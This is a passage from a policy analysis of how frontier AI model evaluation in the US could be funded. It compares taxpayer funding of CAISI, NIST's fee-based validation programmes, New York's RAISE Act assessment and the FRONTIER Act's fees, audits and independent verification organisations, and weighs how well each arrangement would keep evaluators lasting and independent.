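| Repeat checks and accuracy pay | Make accuracy a goal | Leniency can cost the examiner money | Little effect |
| Formula charge on an industry | Companies don't negotiate the work in return for paying | Total follows the regulator's costs | Companies must pay, but can sue over the formula |
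| Private body with compulsory membership | Industry board members have a say | No member can leave easily | Members can still lobby or sue |

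## Who pays for frontier model evaluation, in law and in current proposals

Taxpayers pay for the US government's testing of frontier models. For fiscal year 2026, Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's research and measurement work on AI, and up to $10 million to expanding that work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. The CAISI funding is small, at most about what the FDA charges in fees for two new drug applications.

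Britain's AI Security Institute has about $80 million a year, roughly eight times as much as its US counterpart, going by the comparison in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It is part of a government department, so taxpayers fund it too. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission and runs on the EU budget. The Commission also charges large online platforms an annual fee, but that fee pays only for work under the Digital Services Act.

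CAISI has also received one large sum from outside its yearly budget. In July 2024 the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies pay for new technology, awarded $13.8 million to the departments of Energy and Commerce, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). MeriTalk reported that $10 million of this went to CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. That equals the most that CAISI could receive from Congress for all of 2026.

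### How much Congress might give CAISI

In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish CAISI in law. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so CAISI would still depend on the yearly appropriations act for the money.

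Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" for all the work it would assign to CAISI. He offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, admitting that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but worried that a larger figure might endanger the bill. Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many technical experts CAISI could hire.

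*Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its spending bill, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole but no separate amount for CAISI.

Some of CAISI's problems have little to do with money. It hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been running it since, ABC News reports. CAISI has also stopped publishing its findings about particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could let politics shape the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more funding. The centre has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super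 Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to Roll Call, the House science committee's bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the initials CAISI.

At least one developer wants CAISI to have more. OpenAI, whose models it tests, has asked policymakers to give it more money and support.

### Testing by agreement

CAISI has agreements with five developers. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, whose models it will evaluate before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue in revised form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

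The agreements are voluntary. So is a framework for testing frontier models that the White House finished in August 2026 but did not publish, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In September President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration has not explained how it will check that they comply.

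This matters for funding because companies can avoid a fee for a service they don't have to use. The FDA can charge for an application because a company can't legally sell a drug without approval. If CAISI charged for evaluations, a developer could, for now, decline to have one.

### The services NIST already charges for

CAISI's parent has long experience of charging companies. NIST runs a programme that validates cryptographic modules, the pieces of hardware or software that encrypt data. US agencies may use only validated modules to protect sensitive information, so a company that wants to sell to them needs NIST's approval. The process has three steps:

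1. The company chooses a private laboratory that NIST has accredited, and pays it to test the module against a federal standard.
2. The laboratory sends its results to NIST.
3. NIST reviews them, together with a Canadian government agency, and lists the module as validated if it passes. NIST charges a fee to recover the cost of its review.

NIST also charges the laboratories fees to apply for accreditation, to have its assessors check their competence, and to keep their accreditation from year to year.

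The company being tested picks and pays the tester, an arrangement that went wrong with credit ratings and with pollution audits in Gujarat. It is less worrying here because NIST reviews the results before it approves anything, and because laboratories test against a detailed written standard, which leaves them less room for generous judgement. Frontier model evaluation has no comparable standard. A laboratory can check whether a cryptographic module uses an approved algorithm, but evaluators still disagree about how to establish that a model could not help somebody build a weapon.

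Under the 1952 Act on agency charges, CAISI could probably bill a developer for an evaluation the developer had requested, but NIST would need separate legal authority to keep the money. Billing the whole industry would require a new statute.

### New York's charge on large developers

New York has passed such a statute, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one on 27 March 2026, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

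Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes a charge on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Such a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. The state's Department of Financial Services, which oversees banks and insurers, will house the office that administers the Act.

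In the terms used so far, this is an assessment. The office's costs determine the total, and the department divides them among the developers "in pro rata shares". The Act doesn't specify a sum or what the shares should be proportional to. Suppose the office cost $5 million a year and only two companies had to pay, one with revenue of $1 billion and the other with $99 billion. If they split the bill equally, each would owe $2.5 million, but if they split it by revenue, the smaller company would owe $50,000 and the larger one $4.95 million. The office has the power to make rules, so it could use a rule to set the basis for the shares.

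Companies are banned from operating without paying, but the specific penalty for not paying is mild. A company that fails to file its statement, or to correct false information in it, can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year. For an unpaid assessment, the office can levy an amount equal to what the company owes. DWT describes this as recovery of the unpaid sum. If that is right, a company that ignored its bill would risk little more than having to pay it later.

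The money pays for administering the Act's duties, which are mostly about disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Normally every three months, they must also send the office a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The office reviews the incident reports, keeps a public list of the developers that have filed, and will write an annual report from 2028.

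None of this creates a testing programme. A developer must describe in its framework how it uses outside parties to assess catastrophic risk, but the Act doesn't give the office its own evaluators or require it to appoint any. The office's rule-making power expressly includes further reporting and publication requirements, which could bring it more information but would leave the testing to developers.

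California legislators considered a similar charge earlier. Drafts of SB 1047, the frontier model bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created a Frontier Model Division and let it charge developers for filing safety certifications. The fees could not have exceeded the reasonable cost of the work, and the division would have needed an appropriation to spend them, as the US patent office does to spend its fees.

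New York's charge may not last long. The Trump administration has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome, and DWT warns that the RAISE Act could be a prime target. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would also bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, its sponsors aimed that clause at the RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315. If New York could no longer enforce the duties, its office would have little left to administer and charge for.

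### What the FRONTIER Act would make developers pay for

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026, having worked on it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would create a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and put developers into tiers according to their size over the previous three years:

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main additional duties |
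|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model, report safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, register and pay a fee |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain an independent verification organization (IVO) |

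All three tiers apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise that threshold or the amounts in the table, but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, some could fall below the threshold and stop paying.

The bill has three separate payments, and only one of them goes to the government.

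The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every large developer to file a disclosure statement each year and pay a registration fee. The Under Secretary would have to set the fees high enough to cover the expense of "administering this subsection", which deals only with registration. Keeping a register of a few companies is cheap, so the fees would probably be small. A company that didn't pay would face a penalty of $10,000 a day, far more than New York's. The clause doesn't specify whether the Under Secretary could spend the fees without an appropriation.

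For the annual compliance audit, a large developer would hire an outside auditor to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The developer picks the auditor and may pay it, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on what the auditor finds. This rules out the most direct reward for leniency, but the developer could still hire a different auditor the following year.

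An IVO would have a harder job than the auditor because it would have to judge whether a very large developer's safeguards were good enough, including for models the company uses only internally. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The developer would have to give the IVO access to its staff, systems and unredacted records, and the IVO would report at least every six months.

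The developer would choose its own IVO from those the Under Secretary had licensed. The section on IVOs requires the developer to "retain" one, which presumably means paying it a price the two agree on, but has no clause about pay. The two restrictions on paying auditors, on financial interests and on payment by result, are in the section on compliance audits and aren't repeated for IVOs.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write most of the rules on conflicts of interest, which would have to require IVOs to report their sources of funding and check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. She could license an IVO only if it had shown that it was independent of the AI industry, and would have to revoke the licence if that independence was later compromised. It isn't obvious how an organisation whose main customers are a few AI developers could meet this test. The regulations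 would have to set a limit on how much income an IVO could receive from one developer, or provide another way to fund IVOs.

Several other clauses would make it harder for a developer to buy a favourable report:

- The IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes after seeing the official version first.
- The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether an earlier finding holds up.
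- An IVO can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.
- GAO would report every year on the market for IVOs and on how independent they are.

But the bill largely protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits. If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The risk of losing its licence would therefore give an IVO more reason to be careful than the risk of being sued.

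Each IVO would also propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements and decide whether to approve each proposal, but IVOs could still differ in strictness, and developers would be free to compare them.

Even if developers paid for the assessments, the government would need public money to write the rules, examine IVO applications, read the IVOs' reports and follow up on the worrying ones. The registration fee covers none of that work. The duty to retain an IVO starts no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to do the work. If Congress gave the Under Secretary too few staff to license any IVOs, the largest developers would never have to retain one.

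In August 2026 Suhas Subramanyam, a House member, was pressing for a committee to consider the FRONTIER Act in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing AI systems after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the FRONTIER Act or the House science committee's bill on CAISI has not passed by then, it will lapse and a member of the new Congress will have to introduce it again.

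### Proposals for common funds and industry bodies

Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would deal with its own examiner. Under other proposals, the money would come from the industry as a whole. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called in July 2026 for an industry-funded standards body, closer to FINRA than to the FDA. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, favours a pooled fund.

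With a pooled fund, as in Gujarat, companies don't pay their evaluators directly, but pooling doesn't determine who chooses the evaluators. Developers could pay into one fund and still choose their own evaluators, or a government office could assign them.

ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes fees like the FDA's. For these fees to work as they do for drugs, a law would have to bar developers from releasing a model until an agency had approved it. The RAISE Act makes payment a condition of operating, but a company that has filed its statement and paid doesn't need the office to judge its model safe. The FRONTIER Act comes somewhat closer to requiring approval, since it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but developers would not need approval in advance.

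Another proposal would set the contribution at 0.05 percent of capital spending, a negligible expense for most companies. At that rate, $20 billion of spending would raise $10 million, as much as CAISI's 2026 allocation, and $200 billion would raise $100 million, the amount Obernolte wanted for CAISI.

However, a fixed percentage of capital spending would charge a company that builds its own data centres far more than one that rents computing power, even if both train equally dangerous models. Unlike New York's charge or Ofcom's, it also wouldn't adjust to the cost of the evaluator's work. The evaluator's income could therefore fall sharply in a year when companies stopped building data centres, even if they released as many new models as before.

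Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed legislation in his November 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". It would require outside testing of frontier developers and place evaluators inside their companies. Evaluators who work inside a company all year would need steady pay, so who employs them matters at least as much as the size of the fee.

The table compares the arrangements whose legal terms are clear enough to set side by side.

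| Arrangement | Who pays? | Who picks the examiner? | Who sets the amount? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing | Taxpayers | Nobody needs to, because CAISI does the testing | Congress |
| NIST's validation of cryptographic modules | The company that wants validation | The company, from accredited laboratories | The laboratory and company agree a price, and NIST sets its own fee |
| RAISE Act | Large developers | The Act provides for no examiner | New York's financial regulator, to cover the office's costs |
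| FRONTIER Act: registration | Large developers | The fee pays for no examiner | The Under Secretary, to cover the cost of registration |
| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | Large developers | The developer | The developer and auditor, but pay can't depend on the result |
| FRONTIER Act: IVO | Very large developers, presumably | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer and IVO, unless regulations say otherwise |

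## Whether fees would make frontier model evaluation last

Drug companies defend the FDA's funding because they need its approval and lose money while they wait for it. The triggers and the five-year expiry date give them further reasons. Of these reasons, only the cost of waiting clearly applies to AI developers so far, and more money for evaluators probably would not have shortened the wait in 2026.

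### Whether developers need the evaluator's decision

The FDA's power comes from its control over which drugs may be sold. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry's power, points out that such controls exist for AI only in scattered cases. For example, a cloud service needs a security certification before it can hold federal data, but most AI products need nothing similar.

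A developer that lets CAISI test its model can release it whatever CAISI finds. The developer may still want the test, because outsiders find faults that its own staff missed, but it can get testing elsewhere. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. Developers have little reason to pay CAISI for testing that British taxpayers already fund.

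New York's condition on operating requires a large developer only to pay its share of the state office's costs and to file a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts, renewed every two years. If the office lost half its staff, it would read incident reports more slowly, but no developer would have to delay a release. Developers' next bill would also be smaller, and the same incentive led reactor owners to ask for a cheaper regulator.

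A mandatory review before release would come closest to the FDA's position, but how close depends on what happens when the evaluator runs late. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, commented on a plan that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead, so a developer in a hurry might prefer CAISI to be understaffed. The institute concluded that the rule would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

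| Arrangement | Can a developer release a model without approval? | What happens if the evaluator is short of staff? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Yes | It tests less, and releases go ahead |
| New York's condition on operating | Yes, once it has filed and paid | It reads reports late, and releases go ahead |
| Mandatory review that lapses at a deadline | Yes | Some models go out before it has finished testing them |
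| Mandatory approval, as for drugs | No | Releases wait |

Only mandatory approval gives developers the drug companies' reason to want a well-staffed agency.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that favours a pooled fund, proposes a middle course in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Government examiners would inspect developers continuously instead of approving each release. But during a dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to halt further development or deployment. It would then want a quick answer from a competent examiner, though perhaps only while the dispute lasted.

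### What a delayed release costs

Transformer reports that in 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and that the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. In August, ARI said the administration was "regularly preventing" frontier releases based on unspecified criteria.

Neither source gives the cost of the delays, but Anthropic's revenue allows a rough estimate. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. A delay would cost a developer only part of this, because it could keep selling its older models. If, for example, a new model would have raised revenue by 1 percent, each day of delay would cost about $1.85 million in sales, and 11 days would cost about $20 million. The loss in profit would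 be smaller, since the company would also save on computing. Even so, a developer could plausibly gain from paying several million dollars for a quicker review.

But a shortage of evaluators doesn't seem to have caused the delays. Transformer describes a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, with CAISI playing a minor part. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the model went offline, but the results apparently had little effect on the decision. The Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. A developer in that position would do better to lobby the president's advisers than to pay for more testers.

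Developers might pay for predictability if a law required the evaluator to publish its criteria and made its findings decisive. Congress could also give them some predictability without charging for it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the Secretary would need a fuller written finding to continue the restriction. Developers would have these protections even if the evaluator had little money.

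### Keeping public money in

None of the main AI proposals is known to contain a trigger. The FRONTIER Act, the RAISE Act's charging section and ARI's blueprint have none. The Great American AI Act, a broader draft by Obernolte and Trahan, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and also let it charge verifiers and large developers. The summary of CAISI's funding from Rep. Trahan's office lists no trigger.

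New York has little need for a trigger on public spending, because developers are meant to cover the office's whole cost. CAISI, however, gets about $10 million from taxpayers. If developers began paying it $90 million a year, a Congress looking for savings could easily withdraw the public money and present the cut as a change in who pays. The White House tried this with the FDA in 2017, and the spending trigger for drug review was one obstacle.

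Copying the FDA's triggers would not help much. A floor based on CAISI's 2026 appropriation would be at most $10 million, or a tenth of a $100 million budget, so CAISI's opponents could stop $90 million in fees by withholding $10 million. A trigger works only if the companies already need the agency. Drug companies would fight such a cut because their applications would go unreviewed, but AI developers who could release their models anyway might welcome it.

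A matching rule would protect more public money. If the law allowed one dollar in fees for each dollar from taxpayers, an evaluator with a $100 million budget would need $50 million from Congress. But this rule would also let a hostile Congress reduce the fees by cutting its own contribution, and lawmakers have shown little sign of offering that much. House appropriators' ceiling on new authorisations limited the science committee's bill to $20 million for CAISI, according to Transformer.

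Another option is to use each source of money for different work. Developers could pay for examinations of their own models, and taxpayers could pay for work such as testing foreign models. Congress could still cut the public share, but it would have to give up identifiable work to do so.

### Five years or nine

ARI would let its whole system expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, with GAO reviewing each function first. Nine years is longer than two presidential terms, so the president who signed the law would normally have left office by then. A five-year law would give Congress more chances to correct the fees in a fast-moving field, but it would also give developers more chances to bargain and lawmakers more chances to hold up renewal to get something else they wanted. ARI's regulator would update its safety standards between renewals, so the standards would not have to stay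 fixed for nine years.

The more important difference is that ARI's duties on developers would expire after nine years, along with the examinations. When the drug fee law expires, the FDA loses money but companies still need its approval, so they lobby for renewal. Under ARI, a developer that wanted less oversight could wait for the law to lapse, which it would unless Congress acted. To give developers the same reason to lobby for renewal, a law would have to make the duty to undergo review permanent and let only the fees expire.

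The Great American AI Act would face a similar problem sooner. The Cato Institute notes that most of the Act's major provisions, including the one establishing CAISI, would end after three years. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, so its duties would continue without renewal, but Congress wouldn't be forced to reconsider the funding.

### A hypothetical evaluator with five payers

Suppose an evaluator costs $100 million a year and five developers each pay $20 million. One of them then leaves, perhaps because it merges with another or stops building frontier models.

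| | Each developer pays | Evaluator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Five payers | $20 million | $100 million |
| Four payers, fixed fee | $20 million | $80 million |
| Four payers, assessment that redistributes the cost | $25 million | $100 million |

A company of Anthropic's size could afford either amount. Twenty million dollars is about 0.12 percent of its revenue for the third quarter of 2026, and $25 million is about 0.15 percent. If Anthropic earned as much every quarter, $20 million would be about 0.03 percent of its annual revenue. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts alone reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

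Equal shares would take a far larger percentage of a small developer's revenue. A company with yearly revenue just above New York's $500 million threshold would pay 4 percent of that revenue, or 5 percent after the departure. It would have good reason to demand a revenue-based formula or a cheaper evaluator.

With a fixed fee, the evaluator loses a fifth of its income but probably not a fifth of its work. Suppose $60 million of its budget pays for things all the examinations share, such as secure computers and research into testing methods, and examining each developer costs another $8 million. With four developers, it needs $92 million and is $12 million short. A reserve worth ten weeks of spending, like the minimum the FDA must keep for drug review, would cover that gap for about a year and a half.

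An assessment protects the evaluator's income better but gives developers more reason to object. In the simple version, when one developer leaves, the other four each pay a quarter more. When one of the 95 reactors that pay the NRC closes, the others' annual fees rise by only about 1 percent if the budget stays the same, and their owners still complain about the NRC's costs. The extra $5 million would hardly matter to the largest AI companies. The main danger is that the four would lobby together for a smaller budget, which so few companies could easily agree to do.

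### Whether federal law would end New York's assessment

The FRONTIER Act's override of state law covers only "new substantive obligations" and doesn't mention assessments, so New York might not have to stop charging them.

New York could argue that duties already in force are not "new", and that filing a list of owners and paying a share of an office's costs are not "substantive". The bill names registration as a condition of developing or releasing a model, but it does so in a passage about outside checks on developers, and only where the requirement relates to reducing catastrophic risk. However, the summary from Rep. Trahan's office names the RAISE Act as a target, and reading "new" to spare existing laws would defeat much of the clause's purpose. A court would probably have to decide.

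New York could win that argument and still lose most of the money, because the New York State Senate text lets it charge only for administering the Act's duties, and few of those would be left. The federal registration fee would not replace that money, since it would pay only for the register and not for other work such as reviewing incident reports. The bill would probably replace a broad assessment with a much narrower fee.

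Other forms of override would do less damage. ARI would let compliance with federal law satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. New York's charge would probably survive under that standard, since paying a federal fee doesn't cover the state office's costs. New York's law already lets the office accept incident reports filed under equivalent or stricter federal rules, as long as developers send the state a copy. The override in the Great American AI Act would lapse after three years, and the state's duties could then return, along with the cost of administering them.

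None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September 2026 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unless Congress passes an override in the next few weeks, New York's assessment will take effect first, which would strengthen the argument that its duties are not new.

### Developers with other options and governments that object

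Developers have their own reasons to want federal law to override state law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives them 15 days. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors promote it partly as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The developers that pay New York's fees may therefore support a federal law that would leave the state's office with almost nothing to do.

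They could also prefer a private examiner to a public one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would pay verification organizations of their own choosing, and a company already doing that is unlikely to campaign for a bigger government evaluator that might repeat the work. ARI would keep the government permanently involved by requiring it to conduct some examinations in every field, however many private verifiers there were. But the industry fund in ARI's blueprint would pay private verifiers, and the blueprint doesn't specify who would fund the government's examiners.

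Fees offer even less protection against an administration that dislikes the work. Transformer reports that the White House was behind the removal of CAISI's director, Collin Burns, in April 2026, and that the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its findings. In May the Commerce Department removed details of three testing agreements from its website. All of this could have happened even if CAISI had received ample income from fees.

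Developers might have objected to Burns's removal if they had been paying fees, but the administration might not have listened. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. With only five developers paying, a quarrel between the White House and one of them could make that developer's support a liability for the evaluator.

A law that established CAISI and defined its duties would probably help more, because officials would find it harder to abandon work Congress required. Even then, an administration could leave posts empty or appoint people who did the minimum, as the staff losses at the FDA and NRC suggest.

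### The case for plain appropriations

Some of the most important work would benefit the public without speeding up any developer's release. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger CAISI that would warn the president about urgent AI threats, test models for dangerous abilities and fund safety research. It estimates setup costs of $155 million to $275 million and running costs of $67 million to $155 million a year, and would cover both with new appropriations.

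Taxes are especially well suited to covering setup costs. The centre would need a highly secure computing facility before it could examine some models, so fees for individual examinations would arrive too late to pay for building it. Public funding also doesn't fall when a developer closes or merges. The sums are small for a government that gives the FDA $3.5 billion a year on top of the fees the agency collects.

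The yearly vote remains a weakness, but Congress can reduce that weakness without charging fees. The Federation of American Scientists recommends multi-year funding with its own budget line, so that lawmakers can't quietly cut it within NIST's total. Congress would first authorise the centre for five years, with a GAO review after three, and later make its core functions permanent. A new Congress could still cancel the funding, but it could also repeal a fee law.

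The obstacle is getting Congress to provide enough money in the first place. CAISI has about $15 million this year, a third of it from a loan, according to Transformer. The Federation's lowest estimate of running costs is more than three times the $20 million that the House committee was willing to authorise. Britain funds a much larger institute entirely from taxes, so a legislature can provide the money if it wants to. If Congress won't, an assessment on developers could raise it without much strain on the largest of them, but this would need a new law, and the developers paying it would have little reason to defend it.

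## Whether fees would weaken the independence of frontier model evaluation

A company can influence how an evaluator works without paying it. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, proposed letting developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline for evaluating it. The developer would face no penalty even if CAISI was late because it lacked staff or computing power, and CAISI could not block a release in any case.

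OpenAI wants Congress to fund this work, so the plan involves no fee. Fees could add to developers' influence in the same ways as at other regulators. Developers could bargain over the evaluator's goals, the evaluator could come to depend on their fees, and developers could threaten to withdraw.

### Deadlines that end in release

An FDA reviewer with doubts about a drug can keep it off the market by rejecting it or missing the deadline, yet studies of drug deadlines suggest that reviewers still sometimes rush. Under OpenAI's rule, an evaluator can't hold a model back in either way. If she needs two more weeks to check whether it could help someone build a weapon, people will be using it in the meantime.

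The rule also changes what happens when the evaluator is short of staff. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes 300 days of staff time, the law allows 30 working days, and two developers submit models on the same day. The evaluator finishes one before starting the other.

| Staff | Second model, if releases wait for the evaluator | Second model, if the deadline releases it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Released on day 30, fully tested | Released on day 30, fully tested |
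| 15 | Released on day 40, fully tested | Released on day 30, half tested |
| 10 | Released on day 60, fully tested | Released on day 30, untested |

If developers have to wait for the evaluation to finish before releasing a model, cutting the staff from 20 to 10 delays the second developer by 30 working days, and that developer will probably complain to Congress. The same cut causes no delay if the developer can release the model once a deadline passes, even with the evaluation unfinished.

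Developers can also use up the evaluator's time. If one took ten days to supply a working copy of its model, the evaluator would lose a third of its 30 days. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that developers have limited evaluators' access and demanded very quick results. A law could prevent some of this by starting the 30 days only when the evaluator has everything it needs.

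Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would give reviewers a similarly short time. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that developers share models with a standards body no more than 30 days before release, whereas the FDA's goals allow six or ten months to review a drug. Sharing would be voluntary at first, but later a model would have to pass the body's tests before its developer could release it in the United States. That later stage would work like drug approval if a model had to stay off the market until a late review was finished, but Hassabis doesn't say whether it would.

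Developers have good reason to want a firm deadline, because an evaluator can abuse its power to delay a release. The FDA kept useful drugs waiting for years before 1992, and in 2026 the Trump administration held up several AI models without publishing its criteria. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's plan written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) accepts that the rule prevents a single government censor from blocking a release, but suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. In the example above, one extension of 30 working days would give even the ten-person team time to finish evaluating both models, and the developer would still know the latest possible release date.

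Under the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, an IVO reports every six months, or more often if it chooses, regardless of when models are released. The IVO therefore doesn't have to rush a report before a release, but a new model could be in use for months before a regular report covers it.

Developers already ask for short deadlines, so fees would not create that pressure. But fees would give developers a regular occasion to bargain, as drug companies have every five years, and a strong argument that they should get what they pay for.

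### Who writes the tests

Drug companies negotiate with the FDA over dates and meetings, but the law sets out what they have to prove about a drug. Evaluators of frontier models have no settled standard, so developers could end up negotiating the test itself.

Both plans give developers a part in evaluation. Under Hassabis's plan, the standards body would consult developers on its first tests, and it would later write secret tests so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers and others on measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Developers would supply measurements of their own progress.

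Khan argues that whoever defines such a benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. Suppose the evaluator has to raise an alarm when a model can complete 80 percent of a set of research tasks. A developer could avoid the alarm by getting more tasks that its model can't do added to the set. Every examiner could then score the model honestly and still miss the danger. Capture, as Carpenter and Moss define it, would also be hard to prove, because nobody could point to an agreed standard that the test failed to meet.

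Leaving developers out would probably produce worse tests, since they have much of the relevant expertise. Khan accepts this, and would have CAISI publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say. ARI also wants developers to give input while the regulator writes the standards. Under its proposal, the regulator could relax technical requirements as safety research improved, but could never accept a lower margin of safety than before. This rule would limit what developers could win in later negotiations, though it wouldn't fix an initial standard that was too weak.

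### Keeping industry money out of the standards

Another approach is to let developers pay for some of the work but not the standards. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, proposes dividing the work into three parts. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

- **Standards.** Only money from outside the industry would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean.
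- **Shared tools.** Developers would pay for common testing equipment and software, through an engineering body such as MLCommons. Every evaluator could use them, which would make results easier to compare.
- **Testing.** Institutions with a record of serving the public would evaluate the models. The authors suggest pairing RAND, which has long done classified research, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

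This plan is attractive because setting standards is probably the cheapest part to fund publicly. If it took a tenth of a $100 million budget, the $10 million that Congress allotted to CAISI for 2026 would cover it. Developers could then pay for most of the work without paying the people who set the standards their models have to meet.

However, tools would be hard to separate from standards. Testing software can determine how many attempts a model gets at a task, and a model that fails once may succeed on the tenth try. Developers who paid for the tools could also favour testing for dangers that are easy to measure. The standards body would therefore need enough staff of its own to check the tools, which would raise the public share of the cost.

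Nguyen and colleagues don't name a source for the neutral money. Taxpayers are the obvious source, but Congress has so far been reluctant to spend much on CAISI.

### Income from five developers

An evaluator that earns the same whether a model passes or fails avoids the incentive that seems to have distorted patent decisions. But it may still fear losing a client, especially if it has only a few. Washington Mutual supplied about an eighth of its supervisor's revenue, whereas an IVO with two clients that pay equal fees would get half its income from each.

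ARI would cap the share of an IVO's revenue that could come from any one developer, at a level "calibrated for the market's size". Simple arithmetic shows why the cap needs to depend on the market's size. Suppose five developers each hire one IVO for the same fee, and the IVOs have no other income.

| Most income allowed from one developer | Clients each IVO needs | IVOs that five developers could support |
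|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 25% | 4 | 1 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | None |

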